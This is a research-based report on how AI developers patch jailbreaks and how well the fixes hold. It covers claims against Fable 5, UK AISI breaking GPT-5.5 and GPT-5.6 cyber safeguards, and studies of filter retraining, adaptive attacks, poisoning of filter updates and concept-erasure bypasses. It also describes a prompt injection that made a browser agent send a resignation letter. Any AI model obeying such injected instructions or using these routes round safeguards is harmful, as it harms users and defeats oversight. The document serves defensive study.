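Two people publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, one before the withdrawal and one after. Shortly after the June launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what the hacker said was the model's system prompt. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

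Anthropic also distinguished between the model's own refusals and the classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. It said Pliny had persuaded the model to keep talking after it declined, which is possible with nearly every language model, but the classifiers had stayed on. A review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had got past them to produce truly dangerous material. Anthropic conducted that review itself, but screenshots of general information would not show that the classifiers had failed, and the claim predates the June patch.

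The later claim came from Vitto Rivabella, a security researcher, in a thread on X about two days after Fable 5 returned. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) summarised the thread. Rivabella described rewording requests and changing their context many times, which eventually produced mixed results, including disinformation and some potentially harmful material. He presented this as a partial success against filters that analysed a request's meaning as well as its words, and found it hard to keep the system jailbroken. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly.

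Even if Rivabella's account is accurate, it does not give a time to bypass for the June patch. The patch was meant to stop Fable 5 from helping to find and demonstrate software flaws, and the published summary mentions no such result. Disinformation was also not among the subjects Anthropic listed for Fable 5's new classifiers at launch. The thread does suggest that a user could get some unwanted answers within days, with a lot of effort.

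When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. These reports should at least leave a dated record, which may make later claims easier to assess.

### Narrowing the biology block, August 2026

While the June patch made the cybersecurity filter stricter, Anthropic was preparing to loosen its biology filter. It had launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. In one harmless test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy.

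Useful and dangerous work are especially hard to separate in this field. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Live vaccines require researchers to grow the germ the vaccine protects against. A filter that blocks questions about toxins or germs will therefore block medical research, but if it allows anything described as research, users can easily get past it by lying about their purpose.

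Anthropic chose to start with the broad block and correct it later. It argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, including for the many users who never ask about biology. The revised classifier took effect in Anthropic's own products on 6 August, 58 days after launch, and was to reach the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft later. For a time, the same biology question could get an answer from Fable 5 in one product and a fallback in another.

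Most of the 85% cut in biology fallbacks was meant to help with ordinary questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and doctors could also get more help with clinical tasks. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so Anthropic does not recommend it for professional biology research. These requests now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which should make the remaining mistakes matter less.

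A developer could get the same drop by raising the score at which the classifier blocks requests, but that would also let more harmful requests through. Anthropic says its retrained classifier is instead better at separating harmless requests from dual-use ones. It gave no figure for how many harmful requests the old and new versions miss, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection, if any, the change removed.

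When attackers are rare, even a large improvement leaves many false positives. In the invented example above, a classifier with 85% fewer false positives would still block about 6,000 harmless sessions along with 99 harmful ones.

Complaints from paying customers gave Anthropic a reason to loosen the cybersecurity filter as well. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. The Axios article, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), reported on 1 September that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. But Anthropic's help page still warns of "high fallback rates" for routine security work. As of September, it listed biology, but not cybersecurity, among the categories with the fewest false positives.

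## OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6: repeated rounds of testing and repair, 2026

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that jailbroke Fable 5 in tests, also got past the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI changed the safeguards in response. Expert testing around the time of release prompted these fixes, rather than a public scandal, and OpenAI seems to have made most of them before the general public could use the models.

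In this case an outside body, AISI, took part in the same cycle of finding, fixing and retesting that reporters and users went through with Bing and Grok. AISI's results are known mainly from OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports published with its models. OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate its safeguards' failures, so those findings are credible, but its statements that the repairs worked have less outside support.

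### GPT-5.5: a repair that AISI could not check

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with an earlier version of the two-stage filter it later used for GPT-5.6. It had tightened the filter to stop ordinary users from searching for software flaws on a large scale or linking several exploits into one attack.

AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the jailbreak elicited forbidden content for every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer, multi-step tasks.

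OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The version AISI received for retesting had a configuration problem, which OpenAI did not explain, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model without that confirmation.

OpenAI also had other outside experts run campaigns to attack the model. It reported that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified from those campaigns. This is some evidence that the repairs stopped known attacks, but it does not cover AISI's jailbreak. OpenAI gave no dates for AISI's finding or the updates, so patch latency is unknown.

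### GPT-5.6: a jailbreak in every round

A similar weakness in GPT-5.6 could do more damage because the model was better at hacking. Its largest version, Sol, completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI had estimated the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The simulated network was smaller and simpler than a real company's, and nobody was defending it.

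OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview and made it generally available in July. It said that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and in doing so found the attack whose success rate it cut from 10% to zero.

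AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking again after OpenAI changed the system. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. The jailbroken model also appeared to keep its full ability on public hacking tests.

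These results weaken OpenAI's argument that a serious cyberattack is hard because the attacker needs a new jailbreak for each of many exchanges. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can reuse it throughout. OpenAI recognises this and focuses on stopping universal jailbreaks, but AISI kept finding them.

AISI had advantages that real attackers lack. It could read the reasoning of the model that checked for dangerous responses, read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and see immediately what the classifiers had detected. Outsiders see little more than an answer or a refusal, and may lose their accounts after repeated attempts. They would probably have taken longer to find the same jailbreaks, but OpenAI does not estimate how much longer.

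By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported. AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Four private companies began testing on 3 June, and OpenAI was more definite about their findings, saying it had dealt with all of them before launch. OpenAI published no AISI results on the last repairs to GPT-5.6.

| Model and tester | What the tester found | OpenAI's repair | Evidence that the repair worked |
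|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, AISI | A universal cyber jailbreak, after six hours | Several updates | None from AISI, because of the configuration problem |
| GPT-5.5, other outside experts | Serious cyber jailbreaks | Changes to the safeguards | OpenAI says the launch version blocked all verified cases |
| GPT-5.6, AISI | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | Work on each reported jailbreak | AISI found more in each later round, with no published check of the last repairs |
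| GPT-5.6, four private companies | Weaknesses that OpenAI did not list | Fixes for all findings before launch | OpenAI's statement |
| GPT-5.6, OpenAI's automated search | A universal jailbreak with a 10% success rate | Further safeguards | The same attack fell to 0% in OpenAI's test |

OpenAI's other figures also suggest that repairing particular attacks did little to improve detection in general. OpenAI reported that its monitoring system caught 81.6% of a deliberately difficult set of high-risk cyber examples during the preview and 80.6% at general release. The set may have changed between the two tests, and the model itself may refuse some requests that the monitor misses. Even so, the system missed about a fifth of these examples, although it completely stopped one known jailbreak.

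### Forty times the expert effort

AISI found a jailbreak in every round, but safeguards can still become harder to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measured how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in two unnamed leading AI systems released six months apart. The first system took 10 minutes, because the expert could use a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack, an increase that AISI puts at about 40-fold.

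Both attacks worked about equally well once the expert had found them. By then, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems answered almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

The 40-fold figure comes from a single pair of systems, which may have had different developers, so it does not measure how fast safeguards improve in general. AISI found much less progress outside biology. It suggests that a subject is easier to defend if it has few harmless uses, and notes that some safeguards cover only one subject. Cybersecurity has many harmless uses, which may be why GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards lasted only six hours in 2026. The better of the two biological safeguards had lasted slightly longer earlier.

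It is hard to say whether GPT-5.6 improved by this measure, because "within hours" could mean two hours or twenty, and AISI's extra access makes any comparison with earlier tests uncertain.

More capable models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found almost no relationship between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, meaning that test scores accounted for under 10% of the variation in resistance). A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a form of writing that its weaker monitor cannot. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

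Expert time also becomes a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, AISI introduced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attack that runs overnight may take little expert time but a lot of computing power, so testers need to report both.

### Why a stronger system still breaks

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how one repair can greatly increase the time an attacker needs, while the next adds little. Suppose a system has one well-known weakness and 20 obscure ones. An expert would need an average of 10 minutes to find the well-known weakness and 140 hours to find any particular obscure one, but has to find only one of the 21.

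If the expert finds weakness *i* at an average rate of λᵢ per hour, and the searches are independent, the expected time to the first success is

*T* = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ).

The well-known weakness has a rate of 6 per hour, and each obscure one has a rate of 1/140 per hour.

| Weaknesses remaining | Expected time to find one |
|---|---|
| 1 well-known and 20 obscure | Just under 10 minutes |
| 20 obscure | 7 hours |
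| 19 obscure | 7 hours 22 minutes |
| 10 obscure | 14 hours |
| 1 obscure | 140 hours |

Fixing the well-known weakness makes the search about 43 times longer, but fixing one obscure weakness after that adds only 22 minutes. If a developer repairs one reported jailbreak at a time, testers would therefore find another after roughly the same amount of work, much as AISI did with GPT-5.6. To double the search time again, the developer has to fix ten obscure weaknesses, preferably with one repair that covers a whole family of attacks.

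Whether testers find a jailbreak also depends on how long they look. Under the same assumptions, the chance of finding one within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). A team with 40 hours would have a 99.7% chance if the expected time was 7 hours, but only a 44% chance if it was 70 hours. The number of hours is therefore more informative than whether the system broke, and a finding of no jailbreaks means little unless the testers report how long they searched.

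Real searches are less random than this. Experts learn from failed attempts, and a developer can introduce new weaknesses while repairing old ones. Both make it harder to reach a point where no weaknesses are left to find.

Seven hours of expert work will put off most casual users, but a criminal group or a government can easily devote that much time. The attacker can also share a universal jailbreak, so only one person has to do the work. The speed of the next patch therefore matters. A jailbreak that takes seven hours to find and works for 30 days requires 14 minutes of work per day of use, compared with seven hours if the developer blocks it after one day. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a round-the-clock programme for investigating and responding to new jailbreaks. Fast repairs can keep increasing the work an attacker has to do, even if the developer never finds every weakness.

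AISI also sees value in strong safeguards that keep a dangerous ability out of most attackers' reach for a while, because defenders can use that time to prepare. The benefit is temporary, since other developers can build models with the same ability more cheaply each year, and some of those models will have weak safeguards or none.

### What a retest has to include

Retesting a patch starts with the reported attack, but the result is useful only if testers have the system that users will get. AISI's problem with GPT-5.5 shows how easily testers can end up with a different one. The test system needs the same model, filters, blocking thresholds and entry point as the public service. Testers can have extra information about how the safeguards work, as AISI did with GPT-5.6, as long as the safeguards are the same.

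One product name can cover several configurations. A repair to the internal-activity classifiers on the two larger GPT-5.6 models would not protect the smallest model, Luna, which doesn't have them. Vetted security professionals get looser restrictions and a special model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which need separate tests.

The service can also change after the test. In August OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in Codex, its programming tool. It applied the same safeguards to the new versions, but that does not guarantee the same protection, because a changed model may respond differently to an old jailbreak. A developer would need to repeat the July attacks on the August models to find out.

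New testers matter because the people who wrote a patch know which attack they wanted to stop and may test it only against similar attacks. The four companies that tested GPT-5.6 had worked with OpenAI on many earlier launches. OpenAI considers this an advantage because they already know its rules. But experienced testers may keep looking for flaws in the same places, so it makes sense to add people who have never seen the system.

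Automated tests can also include attackers that were not used to train the model. For the more capable GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used attacking programs to write a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Half came from a program that was not used to produce Astra's training data, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because the prompts were written to defeat earlier models, and it covers only the models' own refusals, not the filters around them. But Astra's high score on a set that included an unfamiliar attacker suggests that it had learned more than a list of known prompts.

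The last requirement is to test against new kinds of attack. OpenAI tested Astra and its safeguards in three steps. It first repeated old cyber jailbreaks, and none produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. It then tried systematic variations on known attacks, which also failed. OpenAI found further jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits only in the third step, when it searched for new techniques. It made more repairs and was still testing them when it published the card.

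Four private companies also tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI had better access for its own search, including to the model's reasoning, which may explain why it found weaknesses that the companies did not. The card's section on jailbreak testing lists no test by AISI, so it is unclear from that section whether AISI could still break the safeguards within hours.

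Even a perfect score against a varied set of attacks means little if the sample is small. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and each attempt is independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row, but a 74% chance of failing 30 times in a row. Thirty failures are therefore weak evidence that a patient attacker could not get through.

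Testers also need to send harmless requests, because a developer can stop any attack by blocking almost everything. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, did this with Astra and its safeguards. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%.

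## Experiments on patching the filter and on patching the model

Developers rarely report how well a different patch would have worked. Microsoft, for example, never showed how a retrained filter would have compared with its list of blocked words. Researchers can make that comparison by running the same attacks against several patches. Their results suggest that a retrained filter stops many more variations of an attack than a list of text patterns does, although a determined attacker can often still get past it. Changes to the model address the underlying behavior more directly but usually take longer, and attackers have often recovered the abilities that developers tried to remove.

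### From one attack to a thousand examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that no defence would stop every jailbreak and measured how much protection a developer could gain from seeing only a few successful ones.

They put Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, in front of three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. It read each request before the model did. They then used six kinds of jailbreak. One led the model towards a forbidden subject over several turns, for instance, and another wrote the request in a cipher. The experiment had five steps:

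1. Observe a few successful attacks of each kind, in the hardest version only one.
2. Ask another language model to summarise how the attack works and write similar attacks with other harmful aims, making 1,000 attempts for each kind.
3. Update the defence, using these variants and a set of harmless requests.
4. Attack again with the same kinds of jailbreak and new aims, then with altered versions, such as a different cipher.
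5. Send harmless requests from real users and count the refusals.

A filter retrained only on copies of the observed attacks still let through about 12% of attacks, compared with about 1.3% when it was also trained on machine-written variants from the full 1,000 attempts. The variants helped even though some were poor. In one case, the model was supposed to write a jailbreak about bombs but instead wrote a request for a device to warn neighbours of an emergency.

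### Five kinds of update

The researchers compared five ways to use the variants. The table shows results for one observed attack of each kind, averaged over the three models.

| Method | What the update does | Known kinds of attack | Altered attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the filter | Success falls more than 240-fold | Success falls more than 15-fold, the best result |
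| Regex | Blocks text patterns written by a language model | Success falls more than 15-fold | Much weaker than on known kinds |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of requests | Some reduction | Much weaker than on known kinds |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the filter the five most similar past attacks | Some reduction | Holds up better than text patterns |
| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder of the rules to the user's request | Some reduction | Sometimes better than on known kinds |

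At the average rates for the retrained filter, an attack that used to work 60% of the time would work about once in 400 attempts, or about once in 25 if the attacker altered it in one of the ways tested.

Text patterns are a more flexible form of keyword block. They worked well against attacks that resembled the observed ones but much less well once the wording changed, as Microsoft found with Bing. The filter retrained on the same examples detected more of the altered attacks.

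It also caused the smallest increase in refusals of harmless requests. Peng and colleagues had set its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data at its pre-update level, so the filter did not improve simply by blocking more. But the harmless requests came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, after automatic tools had removed inappropriate ones. The training examples came from the same collection. The test therefore provides little evidence about borderline requests, such as a programmer asking for help with a security flaw.

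### What the test leaves out

The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody revised an attack after finding out what the updated filter blocked, as the users of Bing and the testers of GPT-5.6 did. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the updates work might design jailbreaks to exploit them. The developer had also seen at least one example of each of the six kinds of attack, so the results do not show how the filter would handle a new kind.

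The experiment also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the model had answered. In practice, somebody may use a jailbreak for weeks before anyone else notices.

Even a fast update comes too late for the first victims, so the researchers consider the approach better suited to cases where each failure does little harm and an attacker needs many exchanges.

### Updates in running services

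Anthropic adopted the approach for its classifiers against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts that people had written while attacking an earlier system. The company split the prompts by date and trained a classifier on variants of the older half. The success rate of the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

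This test is more realistic than one with preset alterations, because people wrote the later prompts with more experience of the system. But they were still attacking the old classifier, so the test does not show how they would have responded to the new one.

Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to make the new classifier and another one or two hours to test it, but releasing it could take days. The company expected that it could fix many jailbreaks in one to ten days but would need weeks or months for those that revealed a basic weakness. In June 2026 it retrained Fable 5's classifier in under three weeks, which fell between those two estimates.

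These delays determine how often a working jailbreak is available. If each fix takes *L* days and the next public jailbreak appears *G* days after the fix, the share of days on which one works is

*f* = *L* / (*L* + *G*).

Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in five to ten. To stay at one day in ten, the gap between a fix and the next jailbreak (*G*) has to be nine times as long as the time taken to fix each one (*L*). A developer that takes one day per fix needs a gap of nine days, and one that takes ten days needs a gap of 90.

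The new classifier also had a higher false-positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably correct this by adding harmless examples of advanced biology.

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has published a more detailed record. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that has updated the company's commercial filter since April 2026. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, which has an interest in good results.

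Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then take about five hours to write roughly 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The system spends three more hours checking and selecting examples and six hours training the filter, for a total of 16 hours. Two of the six threats studied in detail needed extra training and took 24 hours. Sangfor's staff had previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat.

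These figures exclude the time before somebody noticed the threat, so full patch latency was longer. Over about two months, the system dealt with 14 of the 15 threats that arose. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the examples were weak in that language, and staff had to take over.

The harmless examples seem to have been essential. The original filter caught only 43% of the gambling requests it should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 18% of the harmless ones. After the update, it caught 99% and wrongly blocked 1.5%. The original filter already caught 97% of role-play jailbreaks, but it also blocked two-thirds of harmless role-play. The update reduced that share to under 2% without letting more attacks through.

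To save time, a developer might train only on examples that the old filter misclassified or classified with low confidence. When Ming and colleagues tried this for gambling, the filter caught fewer harmful requests and wrongly blocked nearly 9% of harmless ones. The filter also needed some easy examples to retain what it had already learned.

Sangfor also guards against a new patch undoing an old one. Each update trains a fresh filter on the examples kept from every earlier threat. The system does not release the new filter if its score on any earlier threat drops by more than five points.

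Other researchers train filters against an automated attacker instead of waiting for reports. *DARWIN* (2026) uses an attacking program that keeps developing new jailbreaks and a filter that keeps learning from them. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine test sets. That is a good result, but the test sets were fixed, so it doesn't show how well the filter would work against attackers who adapt to it.

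### How quickly a filter goes out of date

A filter gets worse at catching jailbreaks over time if nobody updates it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) sorted 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from 2023 by date. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained a detector every week on new requests, using its own judgements as labels so that nobody had to label new examples. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. It worked because most jailbreaks in the collection changed gradually. A detector can recognise a slightly altered attack, learn from it and then recognise a further alteration.

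This method can fail when an attack is completely new, because the detector labels it harmless and may then learn to treat similar attacks as harmless. The researchers therefore built a separate monitor. It takes the reusable part of a suspicious prompt, combines it with questions already known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. The monitor missed more jailbreaks overall and had more false positives than the weekly detector, but it found some new attacks that the detector had missed. The researchers suggest using it to alert staff, who can then decide whether to act.

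Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to avoid it. Their figures therefore apply to jailbreaks that users share with each other, which are a much easier problem than targeted attacks.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that leading filters stopped as few as 12% of jailbreaks that were not in their training data. Its own filter, which learns from requests that look unusual, stopped all of them after a median of two updates. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, it flagged nothing as unusual and never started an update. A service that relies on odd-looking text to detect new misuse would miss many of the prompts that worked on Bing.

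### Attackers who study the defence

The strongest evidence against trusting a patched filter comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks.

The earlier tests had mostly used old prompts or general-purpose attack programs. This team tailored its attacks to each defence. In its automated attacks, a program generated a prompt and used the result to write the next one. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

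| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of the adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions around the user's text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed every time; 95% for MELON when the attacker knew its design |

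In a selected group of tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues did not test Rapid Response, and none of the 12 defences was updated during the attacks. A developer who keeps retraining might do better. But attackers still face a fixed filter between updates, and the study suggests that good results against past attacks are weak evidence of how a filter will perform against new ones.

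The researchers gave their attackers a lot of computing power. When attacking filters, the attackers also saw a confidence score after each attempt, which users of public services rarely see. They designed the study to find out whether somebody could break a defence, not how much effort a typical criminal would need. The researchers still recommend filters as one layer of protection because filters stop some unsophisticated attacks.

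Anthropic's results are more encouraging. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming of a newer version of the company's filters. No attack got answers to all eight harmful test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The system refused only 0.05% of requests in normal use.

Part of the difference comes from what each study counts as success. In an earlier public challenge on chemical weapons, 339 people got past Anthropic's classifiers on the first question, but only four answered all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours. At most four people succeeded if success means getting detailed answers across a whole subject, but all 339 did if the misuse needs only one forbidden answer.

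### Corrupting the update

Automatic updates also give attackers a new target. In Rapid Response, the developer collects jailbreaks written by outsiders and uses a language model to produce many variants of them. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can influence what the filter learns by planting doctored jailbreaks among the collected ones.

They reproduced the process with Llama Guard 4 as the filter and corrupted 1% of its training data. In some tests, the filter then blocked every harmless request written in a particular format. An attacker could use this to disrupt a service for a chosen group of users or a competitor's customers. In other tests, the filter missed up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a feature the attacker had chosen. The attack sometimes worked even with kinds of jailbreak that the filter had just learned to recognise.

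The researchers did not attack a live service, and before publishing they told the developers they thought might be affected. A real attacker would have to get enough doctored examples into the developer's collection, but a company that invites reports of jailbreaks cannot easily keep all such examples out.

One defence worked well in Huang and colleagues' test. They replaced the model that wrote the variants with Meta SecAlign, which Meta trained to resist hidden instructions, and the share of harmless legal questions that the filter wrongly blocked fell from 98% to zero. But Meta SecAlign was one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, and their attacks on it succeeded 96% of the time. Huang and colleagues had tested it only against fixed attacks, and they expect that a more adaptive attacker could get through.

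Another language model screened incoming reports and missed about 10% of the doctored ones. Sangfor instead requires a person to confirm each new threat before an update starts, partly to make the process harder to corrupt. This can delay the update by up to two hours, which seems reasonable. A person checking in a hurry may still miss a doctored jailbreak, because it can also work as a real one.

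### How long known jailbreaks keep working

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023 for *Do Anything Now*. Five of the prompts worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of those five had been online for more than 240 days.

Many people helped keep such prompts working. The researchers found 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, including 28 whose users kept refining them for more than 100 days. From September 2023, most new jailbreaks appeared on websites that collect prompts, where users could copy one without knowing how it worked.

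In the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts worked less than 10% of the time. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. When they changed 5% of the words in the most effective prompts, the average success rate rose from 47.7% to 77.8%. Changing 10% of the words raised it to 85.7%. The safeguard had stopped people who copied old prompts, but small edits restored much of the prompts' success.

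Old jailbreaks appear to work less often on newer models. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks and catalogues them, ran its catalogue against three successive Claude models. It found 130 jailbreaks that still worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the withdrawal cut the Fable 5 test short.

0DIN did not say how many jailbreaks it tried, so readers cannot calculate success rates from these counts. The count for Fable 5 might also have risen if the test had continued. 0DIN sells a scanner that checks models for such weaknesses, so it has a reason to stress that 11 old jailbreaks still worked and little reason to exaggerate the improvement.

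The way 0DIN builds its catalogue may make new models look better than they are. A jailbreak usually enters a catalogue because it worked on a model that existed at the time. A new model is therefore tested on attacks designed for earlier models, while the attacks best suited to it may not exist yet. The drop to 11 may also be due more to Fable 5's strict filters than to changes in the model.

*JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models from OpenAI and Meta's Llama series and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models. It counted an attack as successful only if the answer was complete and matched the harmful request. Smaller models sometimes seemed safer than larger ones because they could not follow a complicated jailbreak and gave useless answers. A low success rate can therefore result from a lack of ability as well as from good safety training.

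### Retraining the model to refuse

All these filters leave the main model unchanged. A developer can instead train the model to resist a new attack, but Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive. As a result, its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

OpenAI has tried to shorten this delay for the agent in Atlas, its web browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a program that searches for new prompt injections. The program writes a malicious text, tests it in a simulator that shows how the agent would reason and act, then improves the text and tests it again. In one successful attack, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a hidden instruction in an email made it send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

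OpenAI trained the agent on the attacks that had succeeded and, by December 2025, had released the new version to all Atlas users. This shows that a developer can deliver a retrained model as a security update. But OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update or say how long it took, so its effect and patch latency are unknown. OpenAI also uses the same attacks to improve its monitoring and the agent's instructions. The company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved.

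This kind of training changes how the model responds to an attack but does not remove the ability behind the harm. The Atlas agent, for example, still has to be able to send email. Circuit Breakers, another method that retrains the model, is designed to disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Peng and colleagues noted that people had publicly broken the method within hours of its release, and Nasr and colleagues later attacked it with a 100% success rate.

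### Erasing a concept from an image generator

Researchers have also tried to remove a model's ability to produce unwanted content. For image generators, the usual approach is concept erasure, which adjusts the model's parameters so that it no longer produces a particular thing, such as nudity or an artist's style.

Gandikota and colleagues published a well-known version in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. To do this, it predicts the noise *ε* in the current image *x* at step *t*. If the user has asked for a concept *c*, the prediction changes so that the picture moves towards that concept. The researchers trained a copy of the model to move away from it, using this target:

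*ε*(target) = *ε*(*x*, *t*) − *η* [*ε*(*x*, *c*, *t*) − *ε*(*x*, *t*)]

The term in brackets is the change the concept makes to the original model's prediction, and *η* sets how strongly the edited model moves in the opposite direction. The method needs only the concept's name and no pictures. The edited models drew the erased concept much less often, and most other pictures changed little.

The ability was easier to recover than this result suggested. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham and colleagues searched for an artificial "word", a string of numbers that the model processes in the same way as an ordinary word. Given the right one, models edited by several different methods generated images of the erased concepts again, without any further change to their parameters. The edits had mostly broken the connection between the usual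 words and the images.

An ordinary user of Bing or ChatGPT cannot enter such a string of numbers, so this attack matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On a hosted service, erasure could add useful protection behind the filters.

Erasing a concept from the model would still make a poor hotfix. The training may take only hours on a small generator, but the developer then has to check that the model still draws everything else properly, and repeat the work for each model in use. Many misuses also involve no single concept that could safely be removed. Microsoft could have erased the Twin Towers from its generator, but that would have spoiled ordinary pictures of New York in the 1990s. Erasing nudity from Grok would have removed a feature xAI was selling, and might not have stopped edits that put women in bikinis.

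### Unlearning in language models

The equivalent for language models is unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest. Li and colleagues introduced one method, RMU, in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It uses two collections of text, one about the dangerous subject and one about ordinary subjects, and trains the model to reduce

*L* = ‖*h*(*x*₁) − *k***u**‖² + *α*‖*h*(*x*₂) − *h*₀(*x*₂)‖².

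Here *h* is the model's internal activity at a chosen layer and *h*₀ is that activity in the original model. The first term pushes the activity on dangerous text *x*₁ towards a random direction **u**, scaled by *k*, so that later layers can extract little useful information from it. The second term keeps the activity on ordinary text *x*₂ close to its original value, and *α* sets the weight of this term.

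The researchers tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only about one percentage point, though it fell more in subjects closely related to biological weapons, such as virology.

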